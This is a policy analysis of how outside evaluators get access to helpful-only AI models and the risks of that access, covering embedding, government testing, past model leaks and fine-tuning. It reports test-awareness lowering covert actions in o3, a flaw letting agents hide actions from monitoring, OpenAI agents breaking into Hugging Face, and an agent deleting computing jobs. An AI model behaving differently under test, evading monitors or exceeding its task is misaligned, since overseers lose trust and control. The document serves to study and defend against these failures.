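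However, an enclave can increase the risk that a tester misuses a safeguard-free variant. Ordinary remote access already keeps the weights on the developer's servers, so the enclave mainly adds privacy for the tester. If the model in the 2026 pilot had been helpful-only, Google could not have read the exchanges to check whether a tester was asking for help with a real attack. Enclaves are more useful in white-box testing, where the tester's own code has to work directly on the weights.

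### Keeping a log that the developer can't read

The tester could hold the log and open it only if the developer had grounds for suspicion. This takes little effort, but a dishonest employee might edit the log before then. To detect such edits, the developer's servers could compute a fingerprint of each exchange and keep only that. A fingerprint is a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. Tlaie and Farrell propose a related system in which the parties record activity on a blockchain so that regulators can verify it months later. They caution that it may be hard to scale and to fit into existing systems.

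Fingerprints show whether a log is complete and unaltered, but someone has to read the log to judge whether a question was improper. Somebody must therefore decide when to open it and who may read it. Until then, the dangerous answers in the log sit on the tester's computers, where someone might steal them.

An independent third party could instead hold the log and review it during testing. Unlike the two simpler arrangements, this separates the reviewer from both the developer and the tester. But the third party would also hold dangerous material, and would be an attractive target if it served several developers. It would need funding, and staff who understand virology or hacking and have passed the same vetting as the testers. RUSI's list of controls doesn't include such a body.

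The developer could also record only the time, length and number of requests. That would reveal bulk copying and some stolen logins without exposing the questions, but it would miss a tester who asked for five dangerous answers during normal working hours. Or the developer could keep a sealed log and open it after the tester had published its results. The developer would learn of any misuse weeks late, and the tester would need new questions for the next model because the developer would have seen the old ones.

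Tests with fixed questions allow a stricter arrangement. In the 2024 enclave trial, the researcher submitted code and rules about what could enter and leave the enclave. The parties could agree on code that runs the questions through the model, grades the answers inside the enclave and releases only the total score. The developer would never see the questions, and nobody would see the dangerous answers, so a dishonest tester would gain very little.

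Under this arrangement, the biologists couldn't read the answers to spot a refusal or a grading mistake, or follow up an interesting reply. For that kind of exploratory work, someone other than the tester has to be able to read the log. The easiest choice is the developer, under a contract that forbids it to train on the questions, but the tester then has to trust the developer to comply.

### What developers have tried and what comes from other industries

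OpenAI already uses some of the advocates' proposals in its arrangements with SecureBio and its panel of experts. Government testers have received deeper access. Anthropic let AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, evaluate successive versions of its safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave the two institutes details such as filter scores and known weaknesses, but they found no case of outside testers receiving white-box access to a closed model.

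There is much less evidence that the controls prevent misuse. Hurel and colleagues say that the field still needs to collect data on how well the controls work, and that there is no comprehensive framework for reporting incidents publicly. AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. Even if none of those assessments led to a compromise, and AISI would have noticed one, the true risk of a compromise could still be as high as about 9.5% per assessment, at the 95% confidence level.

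Much of the rest of the case comes from other industries. Charnock and colleagues take automatically expiring accounts and limited permissions from general computer security. They also point to the supervised document rooms, escorts and staff screening that other industries routinely use when outsiders inspect a company. These precedents are convincing for stolen passwords and forgotten accounts, because logins at a testing firm fail in the same ways as logins at a bank.

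The comparison with auditors is less helpful on misuse, because a tester who misuses a safeguard-free model may harm people who have no connection with the developer and never agreed to the risk. An auditor who leaks a bank's records mainly harms the bank and its customers, and the bank can sue for its losses. A non-profit with four biologists would have far too little money to compensate the people its tester harmed.

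## The case for testing inside the developer or by the state

Remote access leaves the tester's staff, laptops and notes outside the developer's control. A third approach is to restrict where testing happens or who does it. Some supporters want outside evaluators to work in the developer's offices, on its equipment. Others would reserve the most sensitive access for government bodies, whose staff can hold security clearances and work at classified sites.

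### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay calling for slower development of advanced AI. As a first step he proposed placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, and he committed Anthropic to doing so. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged that his company would do the same.

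Anthropic's Amodei said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, and OpenAI promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators published, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

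The first team has since started work. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, published on 15 October 2026, announced that staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture.

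Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic withholds the architecture because the evaluators may also work for other companies, but will generally try to share it when the stakes justify it. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the team's work.

Anthropic plans three tiers of access:

| Tier | What evaluators get | What they can publish |
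|---|---|---|
| First | Narrow investigations | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Their findings without approval, but with redactions they can dispute in public |
| Third | Access like an employee's | Much the same as in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier, and SecureBio is in the first, where it is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.

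OpenAI had tried a smaller version before the pledges. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people might lose control of AI, each sent one researcher, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The researchers could examine internal code and documents and talk to some technical staff. OpenAI escorted them on site and kept the devices it issued them on the premises. In October the company said it was still "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors, according to CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

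Neither Reuters nor Clubic mentions safeguard-free variants or fine-tuning in its account of METR's terms. METR's team may well be able to use a helpful-only model, because Anthropic builds such models for its own tests and has promised METR access similar to that of its risk teams. Permission to train a model is less certain, since permission to read a company's systems doesn't necessarily include permission to run training jobs on them.

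In the work inside AI developers that it has made public so far, METR examined OpenAI's system for monitoring its AI agents and assessed how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Neither project shows how embedding testers would work for a test in which biologists question a safeguard-free model about viruses.

### How much safer an embedded tester is

The best security argument for embedding is that it creates no new network path to the model. Two attacks on METR show why this matters. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for querying public models and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May attackers systematically probed its public-facing systems and tried, but failed, to reach internal data through an endpoint that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes neither incident exposed sensitive information, but it considered both near misses.

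An evaluator who works on a company laptop in the developer's office doesn't need a key like the one METR lost in March. The transcripts can also stay on the developer's machines, so nobody can steal them from the tester.

Embedding evaluators also adds few people to those who already have access. Suppose 200 employees can query the helpful-only version, and each evaluator is about as likely as an employee to leak or misuse its answers. Six evaluators would then raise the total risk by about 3%.

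But an embedded evaluator still poses an insider risk. A biologist who intends to misuse the model's answers can memorise a few of them, regardless of what happens to the laptop. An escort makes this harder if they know enough biology to notice an odd question.

Evaluators inside a company also see far more than remote testers, who get only the safeguard-free model's answers. METR's team can look into Anthropic's internal systems and talk to its staff, and Anthropic encourages staff to treat the team like colleagues working on alignment risks. RUSI's experts rated the risk of accidental exposure as low for querying a model and high for reading its internals. Embedding evaluators lowers the chance of a stolen login but gives a careless or dishonest evaluator more to leak.

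Under its own rules, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, including which developer made it, and they refer to it by a codename.

Developers want further protection, and Reuters reports that they have discussed having their employees observe embedded teams and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once. The second rule would be hard to staff because capable testers are scarce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in a single exercise, and each company provided access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. If each of the four required its own team of six, METR would need 24 people.

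### When the developer can watch

A company can record everything an evaluator does on its hardware. This helps the company catch misuse but makes it harder for the evaluator to keep test questions private.

Surveillance may also discourage employees from talking to evaluators. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October, saying they had violated its policies on sensitive company information. CNBC reports that two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Even if OpenAI's account is correct, such fear would make embedding evaluators less useful, because much of its value comes from what staff are willing to explain.

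The developer also influences what the public learns. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) presents METR's main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers move faster. METR could list the important evidence it had to leave out, so readers know what kind of evidence is missing, but they can't check the reasoning.

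METR can still disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then. The OpenAI pilot had stricter terms. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

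Evaluators who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. METR and Redwood investigated the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but needed six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They stood by their findings, but said they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this had shaped their judgement in drafting and redacting the report.

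Money can create a similar conflict. The Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay directly for evaluations by Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Non-profits that use their own funding avoid this conflict but still depend on the company for access.

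The teams are also small. Anthropic compares them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, that banks get whole teams of resident examiners and that six people can't audit a leading AI company. Six people probably can't audit everything, but a small team can still find serious faults. In three weeks, the two researchers at OpenAI found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for OpenAI's coding agents to get around security restrictions. A tester who could only send queries to a model would probably have missed these faults. OpenAI says it has fixed all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, though the researchers haven't verified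 this.

### What government testers receive

Developers' formal testing arrangements with governments were voluntary at first. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the US AI Safety Institute, which later became CAISI, had agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test models before and after release. In 2024 the institute and its British counterpart carried out their first joint test, on an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They examined the model's biological, cyber and software abilities, and found that jailbreaks could get it to give answers its safeguards should have blocked.

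Government testers have since received more access than most private testers, including to unreleased configurations and details of the developers' filters. But a developer can withdraw voluntary access, as Anthropic did when it kept its newest model out of AISI's pre-release tests.

There are good reasons to trust a government body with a safeguard-free model. Governments already vet people for secret work and have secure buildings for it. An official who leaks secrets may go to prison, which is a stronger deterrent than a lawsuit against a small non-profit. Some tests also require secret knowledge. Many details of nuclear weapons are classified, so a private tester may have no lawful way to check a model's answers about them.

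Using only one or two government bodies would also limit how many people have access, but those bodies couldn't cover every field. AISI, for example, ran out of time in its tests of Astra. A government institute could hire more specialists or bring in contractors, but then more people would have access.

A state may also want to use what it learns from testing. Testing a model's hacking ability shows which weaknesses the model can exploit, and a government with its own hackers may prefer to keep those weaknesses secret. In 2017 a group published hacking tools widely attributed to the US National Security Agency, and criminals used one of them in the WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. This case from ordinary computer security suggests that a state may keep a dangerous discovery for its own use and that a secret agency can lose control of it.

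Giving one government access may also lead others to ask for it. A company that shares a safeguard-free model with Britain and the United States would need a reason to refuse another country where it does business. If it agreed to each request, the number of holders would grow again, and some would be states hostile to each other.

Governments could instead require testing without doing all of it themselves. The Decoder reports that in June 2026 Amodei called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. A government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk. This would prevent developers from turning testers away, but it wouldn't reduce the number of organisations holding safeguard-free models, because private organisations would still do the testing. Mandatory testing also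 seems unlikely to become American law soon. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes the voluntary accord that President Trump and AI executives signed in September as a signal that there will be no government regulation for now.

### Apollo Research's case for specialist outsiders

Apollo Research, which specialises in detecting deception by AI models, argues for giving outside specialists much deeper access. Its paper *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, concerns loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible.

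Models sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it, so a model that could deceive people might pass every test and behave differently after release. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo edited the written reasoning of o3, an older model. Removing passages about being in a test raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, and inserting such passages lowered it from 24.5% to 18.6%. Outsiders can't run this experiment with ordinary query access, because it requires changing the model's reasoning partway through.

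Reading a model's reasoning doesn't always reveal whether it suspects a test. Anthropic found signs of test awareness in Claude Mythos Preview's internal states 6.5% of the time, but the model mentioned it in writing only 0.8% of the time. Apollo therefore wants evaluators to see these internal states. Where a developer can suppress a model's awareness of being tested, Apollo wants outsiders to be able to do the same.

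It also recommends fine-tuning access and access to versions of models with reduced safeguards. More generally, it proposes that outside evaluators get access equivalent to what the developer's own testers used, unless the developer can show that the evaluators don't need it or that an alternative would work as well. This would reverse the burden of proof, because testers now usually have to justify each request.

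Apollo does this kind of testing, so it has an interest in the outcome, and Anthropic's findings show that a developer can run some of the experiments itself. Still, the o3 results are good evidence that query-only tests can underestimate bad behaviour. An outsider without deeper access can't check a developer's claim to have corrected for this.

The case for safeguard-free variants is weaker. Apollo suggests that these variants could reveal tendencies towards deception or power-seeking that safety training had hidden, but it cites no experiment in which they did. It also lists fine-tuning as a minimum requirement without explaining what it would add to the other forms of access.

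Apollo's proposal is compatible with testing inside the developer and suggests protected, isolated environments for the most sensitive work. It fits less well with a rule that only governments may have deep access, unless governments recruit people with the same skills. The developer could also lower the risk of misuse by leaving its biology filter on, because a specialist looking for deception rarely needs instructions for growing a virus. The cybersecurity filter would be harder to keep on, since some tests for loss of control check whether a model will try to break out of the computer system it runs on.

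## How restricted models have leaked, and through whom

Each of these arrangements depends on a guess about how likely a restricted model is to leak. At least three such models have leaked since 2023. In two cases somebody posted the weights online, and in the third an unauthorized group used the model remotely for about two weeks.

### Meta's LLaMA

Meta announced its language model LLaMA in February 2023 and offered it to approved researchers. According to Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta said it would judge each application separately and consider academics, industry laboratories, and people affiliated with government or civil society. Successful applicants downloaded the weights under a non-commercial licence.

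Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reports that somebody posted a torrent of LLaMA on 4chan, an anonymous message board, on 3 March, a week after Meta began taking requests for the model. A torrent lets everyone who downloads a file pass it on to others, so there is no central copy to delete. Some 4chan users soon said they were running LLaMA on their own machines.

Meta did not name a culprit, telling Vice only that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process". Futurism inferred in *Loose Lips* that the leaker was most likely someone with early access, which is plausible because only approved people were supposed to have the files. But an impostor could have got through the approval process, or a thief could have copied the files from a researcher's computer. Stricter vetting might have stopped an impostor, but it would have done little about a genuine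 researcher who thought everyone should have the model.

The leak was public from the start, so Meta found out quickly. The company sent takedown requests, and at least one copy on the code-hosting site GitHub went offline, but people who had already downloaded the model kept their copies.

Three months later, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023) wrote to Meta. They asked how many researchers it had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered offering remote access instead. They also complained that LLaMA refused very little. When asked to write a note pretending to be someone's son in need of money, ChatGPT refused and LLaMA complied. LLaMA was therefore close to a safeguard-free model, although Meta hadn't made it by removing safeguards from a protected version. The misuse the senators could cite by then was fairly mild, such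 as automating Tinder conversations.

Hurel and colleagues use LLaMA as their example of accidental exposure, which they define as having no adversary. The definition doesn't fit this case well, because Meta intended researchers to have full copies and whoever made the torrent presumably intended to share it. Keeping the weights on Meta's servers would have stopped that person, but security training, one of the controls they suggest for accidental exposure, would not have.

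### Mistral's Miqu

The second leak came from a customer. Around 28 January 2024, a user called "Miqu Dev" posted a model named miqu-1-70b on Hugging Face, and someone linked to it on 4chan the same day, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral CEO confirms leak of new open source AI model*. The model used the prompt format of Mistral, a French AI company, and scored close to GPT-4, then the leading model, on one benchmark. Some people suspected Mistral had leaked it on purpose.

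Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, gave a different explanation on the social network X, in a statement that Slashdot had published by 31 January. He blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers", but did not name the employee or the customer. He wrote that the model was an old one, which Mistral had built on Meta's Llama 2 to start working quickly with a few selected customers.

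The leaked copy was quantised, meaning its weights were stored less precisely so that it could run on cheaper computers. Mensch said it also carried a watermark, a hidden mark that can help an owner recognise a copy or trace where it came from. He didn't say whether the watermark had led Mistral to the employee.

Mistral responded publicly within about three days of the posting. Nobody outside the companies knows whether, or for how long, the employee had been passing the files around before the posting. In a request on the model's page, preserved in Hugging Face's *Might consider attribution*, Mensch suggested that the poster credit Mistral but did not ask for the model to be taken down. Users replied that others had already converted the model to a more precise format and shared it again, so a takedown would have achieved little.

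Mistral could be relaxed about the leak because the model was old and, by Mensch's account, the company had distributed it "quite openly". The case is still informative because the leak came from an employee of a business that had strong reasons to stay on good terms with Mistral. Neither that relationship nor the watermark prevented it.

### Anthropic's Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but kept it from the public because it was unusually good at hacking. In testing, it found thousands of previously unknown weaknesses in major operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave selected companies access to the model through its Project Glasswing programme so that they could fix such weaknesses before attackers had similar tools.

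A small group of outsiders gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos model on the same day. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic's restricted Mythos AI model* reports that they belonged to a private Discord channel where people gather information about unreleased models. They guessed the model's web address from the pattern Anthropic had used for earlier models. Bloomberg first reported the breach on 21 April, after the group had shown Bloomberg screenshots and a live demonstration.

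One member of the Discord group worked for a contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Tom's Hardware's *How a cavalcade of blunders gave unauthorized users access to Claude Mythos* traces the group's knowledge of Anthropic's addresses to an earlier theft of data from Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI models. The thieves had broken into Mercor's systems through compromised open-source software. The group reportedly used Mythos only for simple jobs, such as building websites, so that Anthropic wouldn't notice.

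Anthropic confirmed to CBS News that it was investigating unauthorised access through one of its vendors (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). It said it had detected none beyond the vendor's environment.

The company gave more detail in a risk report that August. A security blogger's summary, rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), says contractors at data-labelling vendors, which write and grade training material, exploited a flaw in a data collection platform. They obtained a key to several AI models, including Mythos Preview, which they could access for roughly two weeks. They didn't get the weights or any customer data.

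The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* adds that Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip, and that the way in had been open for several weeks, possibly since before Mythos was available there.

This is very probably the Discord case, since the month, the model and the vendor route all match, and Bloomberg's story appeared exactly two weeks after the launch. The two accounts describe the method differently, but they are compatible, because using a guessed address would normally also require a key.

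It is unclear whether the group's version had safeguards. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes Mythos in general as having safeguards that greatly reduce its ability to carry out harmful cyber tasks, but that doesn't establish which safeguards were active at the vendor. From May 2025 until April 2026, Anthropic ran all traffic from its human-feedback vendors without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The stolen key worked through a vendor's platform, so those filters may have been off for the group too. Even then, the model's training could have led it to refuse dangerous requests.

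Anthropic cut off the group's access within 90 minutes of learning about it and closed the flaw the same day. *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) said on 23 April that the group could still use the model, but it was repeating an earlier Bloomberg report that may have been out of date by then.

### Leaked weights and leaked access

Meta knew about its leak within days, but knowing made almost no difference because it had already handed out the weights. Anthropic cut off access within 90 minutes of learning about its own leak. The ability to do this is the main advantage of remote access over handing out the weights.

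The advantage depends on somebody noticing the unauthorized access. If the group had Mythos for two weeks, more than 99% of that time passed before Anthropic learned of it, so a faster response would have made little difference. Logs and expiring keys are supposed to shorten this period. Here Anthropic needed an outside tip, and the group had asked the model only for websites, so automatic alarms had little to detect.

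A user whose access is cut off also keeps every answer already received. The Next Web reports that Anthropic engineers, some with no formal security training, asked Mythos to look for serious vulnerabilities overnight and found working attacks in the morning. An intruder with two weeks of access could have collected many such attacks. They would keep working after Anthropic closed the account, until the software's makers found and fixed the vulnerabilities.

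Anthropic found no malicious activity on Mythos between December 2025 and August 2026, which fits the group's claim that it was only curious. But Anthropic had also failed to notice the group, so its finding is stronger evidence against large attacks than against a few careful malicious requests.

The LLaMA and Miqu leaks are strong evidence against sending weights to outsiders. They are much less relevant to the access that testers now ask for, because supporters of remote testing want the developer to keep the weights. The Mythos case is a closer comparison. It shows that people can reach a restricted model through a trusted firm on the day it launches, and that the developer can shut them out quickly.

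### Whether an outside tester has leaked a safeguard-free variant

None of the three cases clearly involves a tester who leaked a safeguard-free variant. The LLaMA leak comes closest, because Meta shared the model with researchers partly so that they would help evaluate it, and the model refused few requests. But the leaker may not have been one of those researchers. In the Mythos case, a contractor who evaluated models was reportedly involved, though as a paid supplier to Anthropic rather than an independent tester, and it is not known what safeguards the model had.

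The real cases that Hurel and colleagues use to illustrate their categories of risk don't include a clear example either. They acknowledge that these cases are not necessarily about outside testing and that companies disclose few incidents. Outside evaluators have had access to unprotected models that they could have leaked. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) confirms that AISI and others ran Claude models without cyber safeguards, and describes accidents in which the models themselves reached real systems.

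This is not very reassuring, because all three known leaks became public through people who wanted an audience. The LLaMA leaker posted on 4chan, Miqu Dev posted on a popular public website, and the Discord group gave a journalist a demonstration. A tester who used a helpful-only model to plan an attack, or sold a login to a foreign intelligence service, would have every reason to keep quiet.

A developer may also miss the problem or choose not to publish it. Anthropic overlooked the vendor platforms in its first risk report, in February 2026. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi credits the August report with revealing a lot that the company did not have to disclose, some of it alarming. If other developers disclose less, their records will look cleaner whether or not they have had fewer leaks.

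### Testers compared with other holders

Testers are a small part of the group that uses restricted models. The published figures are patchy and cover different kinds of access, but the differences in size are large:

| Holders | Number | What they could use |
|---|---|---|
| Workers at Anthropic's human-feedback vendors | About 50,000 people | Models with the blocking biology filters off |
| Members of Project Glasswing | 12 launch partners, including Anthropic itself, and about 40 other organisations | Mythos Preview |
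| METR's team at Anthropic | 6 people | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams can use |

According to rud.is, the vendor workers had about 133 million exchanges with Anthropic's models over the eleven months, or roughly 2,700 each on average. Only the vendors had vetted the workers. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the record of what they would have flagged, so nobody reviewed suspicious exchanges at the time.

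Anthropic later used another model to search the transcripts it had kept. The search flagged 62 that were not deliberate safety tests, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse in them. Anthropic also argues that getting meaningful help with a biological weapon would take repeated conversations over weeks.

The vendor episode isn't a good measure of how safe testers are, though supporters of outside testing can fairly ask why a developer that had exposed models to 50,000 people it hadn't checked would worry about six vetted specialists. Most of the workers had probably never thought of asking about weapons and didn't know the filters were off, and the models may have refused many of those who did ask. A tester knows exactly what a helpful-only version will do, as does anyone who sets out to steal the tester's login.

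Customers are a more direct comparison to outside testers because they also know they have something special. Miqu leaked through a customer with an early copy. David Lindner, chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos through the Glasswing companies. He was estimating from outside, but large companies tend to share a tool among many employees, and the developer can't supervise them all. OpenAI also plans to offer some users less restrictive cyber safeguards through its Daybreak programme, which would increase the number of outsiders with such access.

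A developer's own employees often have deeper access than any of these groups, and they keep it for longer. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage and the theft of trade secrets. According to Hurel and colleagues, he was accused of taking information about the hardware and software of the data centres where Google trains its AI. That information could help a competitor build a working model, though it wasn't one itself.

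Employees aren't always closely watched either. rud.is reports that one of Anthropic's monitors checks 25% of the more consequential actions taken by the company's common coding agents, 0.2% of other internal traffic in which models use tools, and about 0.02% of the rest. The monitor seems designed mainly to catch misbehaving models, and Anthropic has others, so these figures don't show how likely the company would be to catch a dishonest employee.

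One incident suggests that the gaps in monitoring matter. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a highly sensitive group of computers. The agent started other agents, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. Anthropic found out because of the deletions and had no monitoring record to explain them. Logging everything that six outside testers do would be easier than logging all employees' AI use.

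Testers are unlikely to be the largest source of leaks because there are so few of them. Each tester may still pose more risk than most others with access, because the work requires the model versions that refuse the fewest requests.

### Exposure before release

METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) argues against treating a test just before release as the main safety check, because the public is not the only source of danger. A powerful model can do harm as soon as it exists. A thief can steal the weights, an employee can secretly misuse the model, or the model itself can pursue aims its developer never intended while the company is using it internally.

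METR points out that some of these dangers are easier to stop than others. A developer can end public access or forbid its staff to use a model, but once the weights exist, someone may steal them even if nobody is using the model. Turning away every outside tester therefore doesn't eliminate the risk of theft.

Anthropic's account of its security supports METR on this point. Anthropic designed its current weight protections to resist criminal groups, politically motivated hackers and corporate spies. According to rud.is, they are not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states with previously unknown attack methods, and Anthropic says no leading AI developer can yet stop them.

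METR wants developers to secure their weights before they build more powerful models, and to test a model for dangerous abilities before many employees start using it. Testing would happen earlier but wouldn't necessarily involve more outsiders, since METR asks developers to run the early tests. It wants independent experts to scrutinise the developers' precautions. It also accepts that openness can conflict with security, and that keeping a model secret offers some protection. METR's reputation comes from evaluating models, so it has an interest in more scrutiny, but its point about stored weights holds regardless.

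A developer can reply that existing exposure is no reason to add more. Lindner made a similar point about the Glasswing companies when he said a leak became likelier the "more they add to this elite group". He was talking about customers, but the same logic applies to testers. If a company already has 1,000 logins that could be stolen, creating six more still adds to the risk.

This reply is correct, but it applies equally to everyone else who holds the model. Anthropic accepted some added risk when it gave Mythos to dozens of organisations, because it expected them to fix weaknesses in important software. Mozilla, for example, used the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. An outside test can also be worth some risk if it finds a danger that the developer missed. A developer that accepts this trade-off for customers needs a more specific reason to reject it for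 testers.

Outside testers may add proportionally more to the number of people who can use a safeguard-free model than to the number who can use the protected one. Suppose 10,000 people can use the protected model but only 20 employees can use the safeguard-free version. Giving six testers the safeguard-free version adds 0.06% to the first group and 30% to the second. For misuse of that version, 30% is the relevant figure, and the 50,000 vendor workers don't change it unless they could use the same version. Neither figure matters much for theft of the weights if the testers can only send queries.

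METR's argument is therefore strongest on stolen weights. The developers reply most convincingly to the concern about dangerous answers from a version that few people can use. Developers could make their case easier to judge by publishing how many of their employees, contractors and customers can use that version.

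## What fine-tuning rights add to the risk

Querying a safeguard-free variant only gives a tester access to the model's existing capabilities, but fine-tuning may also let the tester add new ones. RUSI's experts rated permission to change a model as the riskiest kind of access, but how much risk fine-tuning adds depends largely on which version of the model the tester starts with.

### How hosted fine-tuning works

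Developers built hosted fine-tuning so that businesses could adapt a model to their own style or tasks. According to OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* guide, the customer prepares and uploads a file of sample requests with good answers, chooses a starting model and a training method, and starts a training job.

The developer's servers then run the sample requests through a copy of that model and adjust the copy's weights slightly to make the sample answers more likely. When the job ends, the altered copy gets its own name, and the customer can query it like any other model. The original model is unchanged, and the customer never receives the weights of either.

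Another method, reinforcement fine-tuning, uses a grader instead of sample answers. The model tries a task, the grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This suits tasks where it is easier to recognise success than to write thousands of good answers, such as hacking challenges.

Suppose the non-profit with four biologists uploads 3,000 questions about laboratory mistakes, with the correct diagnoses, and keeps another 200 for testing. If the original model answers 40% of the test questions correctly and the fine-tuned copy answers 55%, the team has learned that a modest amount of data can improve the model, which a test without fine-tuning would not have shown.

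### Starting from a protected model

Researchers have found that fine-tuning can remove a model's refusals, so a tester who is allowed to fine-tune a protected model effectively has a safeguard-free version. A developer that keeps a list of who can use its helpful-only version should add that tester to the list.

The developer can keep its filters running on the fine-tuned copy, because fine-tuning doesn't switch them off. They protect least in the subject being tested, because the developer usually has to turn them off for that subject.

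### Starting from a safeguard-free variant

If the tester already has a helpful-only model, fine-tuning has few refusals left to remove. The main remaining worry is that the model will learn a new dangerous skill from the tester's data.

The best evidence comes from OpenAI's tests of its open-weight gpt-oss models before their release. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the larger model as dangerous as they could in biology and hacking. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, specialist data and at least a million dollars' worth of computing time. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained one version on biology data and web searching and another on 264 hacking challenges.

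The biology scores improved substantially, but Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the gains to the loss of refusals and to the browsing tool rather than to new skill. On one set of written questions about biological threats, the protected model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the training, it beat the experts' score of roughly 20%. On questions about faulty laboratory protocols, which the model had never refused, it stayed below the experts even after training aimed at that weakness.

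The hacking version improved so little on professional-level challenges that the difference could be due to chance. The original model hadn't refused any of the hacking tests, so there were no refusals to remove. No version completed an attack in realistic simulated networks, even with hints.

Someone who already had a helpful-only gpt-oss with a web browser would therefore have gained fairly little from further fine-tuning. The result may not hold with other models or better training data. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their data was small and incomplete, with no real examples of previously unknown software flaws. The model was also weaker than OpenAI's o3, which is an old model by late 2026.

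A new skill is also of limited use to the testers themselves, because a team that can write 3,000 good answers about laboratory work already has most of that knowledge. The larger danger is that someone else steals the altered copy, since the thief would be able to get some of the specialists' knowledge by asking it questions.

Charnock and colleagues warn that custom datasets could help with misuse if testers store them badly. Someone who stole the 3,000 answers could use them to train an open-weight model, and so might not need a copy of the altered one. The tester's data file therefore needs at least as much protection as the altered model.

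Fine-tuned copies can also last a long time. On OpenAI's commercial service, customers can use a fine-tuned model until the company retires the base model. OpenAI opened GPT-3.5 Turbo to fine-tuning in August 2023, and its *Deprecations* page lists the removal of the model's fine-tuned versions as scheduled for 23 October 2026, more than three years later.

A developer needn't give testers the same terms. It can delete the fine-tuned copies when the test ends, and because they never left its servers, it can be much surer that they are gone than that a tester has kept a promise to delete transcripts. The developer does have to keep track of the copies, since a team that runs 30 training jobs produces at least 30 altered models.

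Fine-tuning may expose technical details if the developer grants it together with other grey-box access, such as word probabilities, which can reveal a model's size. But a tester can fine-tune a model without seeing those probabilities, so a developer worried about trade secrets can list each permission separately in the contract.

### Granting one right and refusing the other

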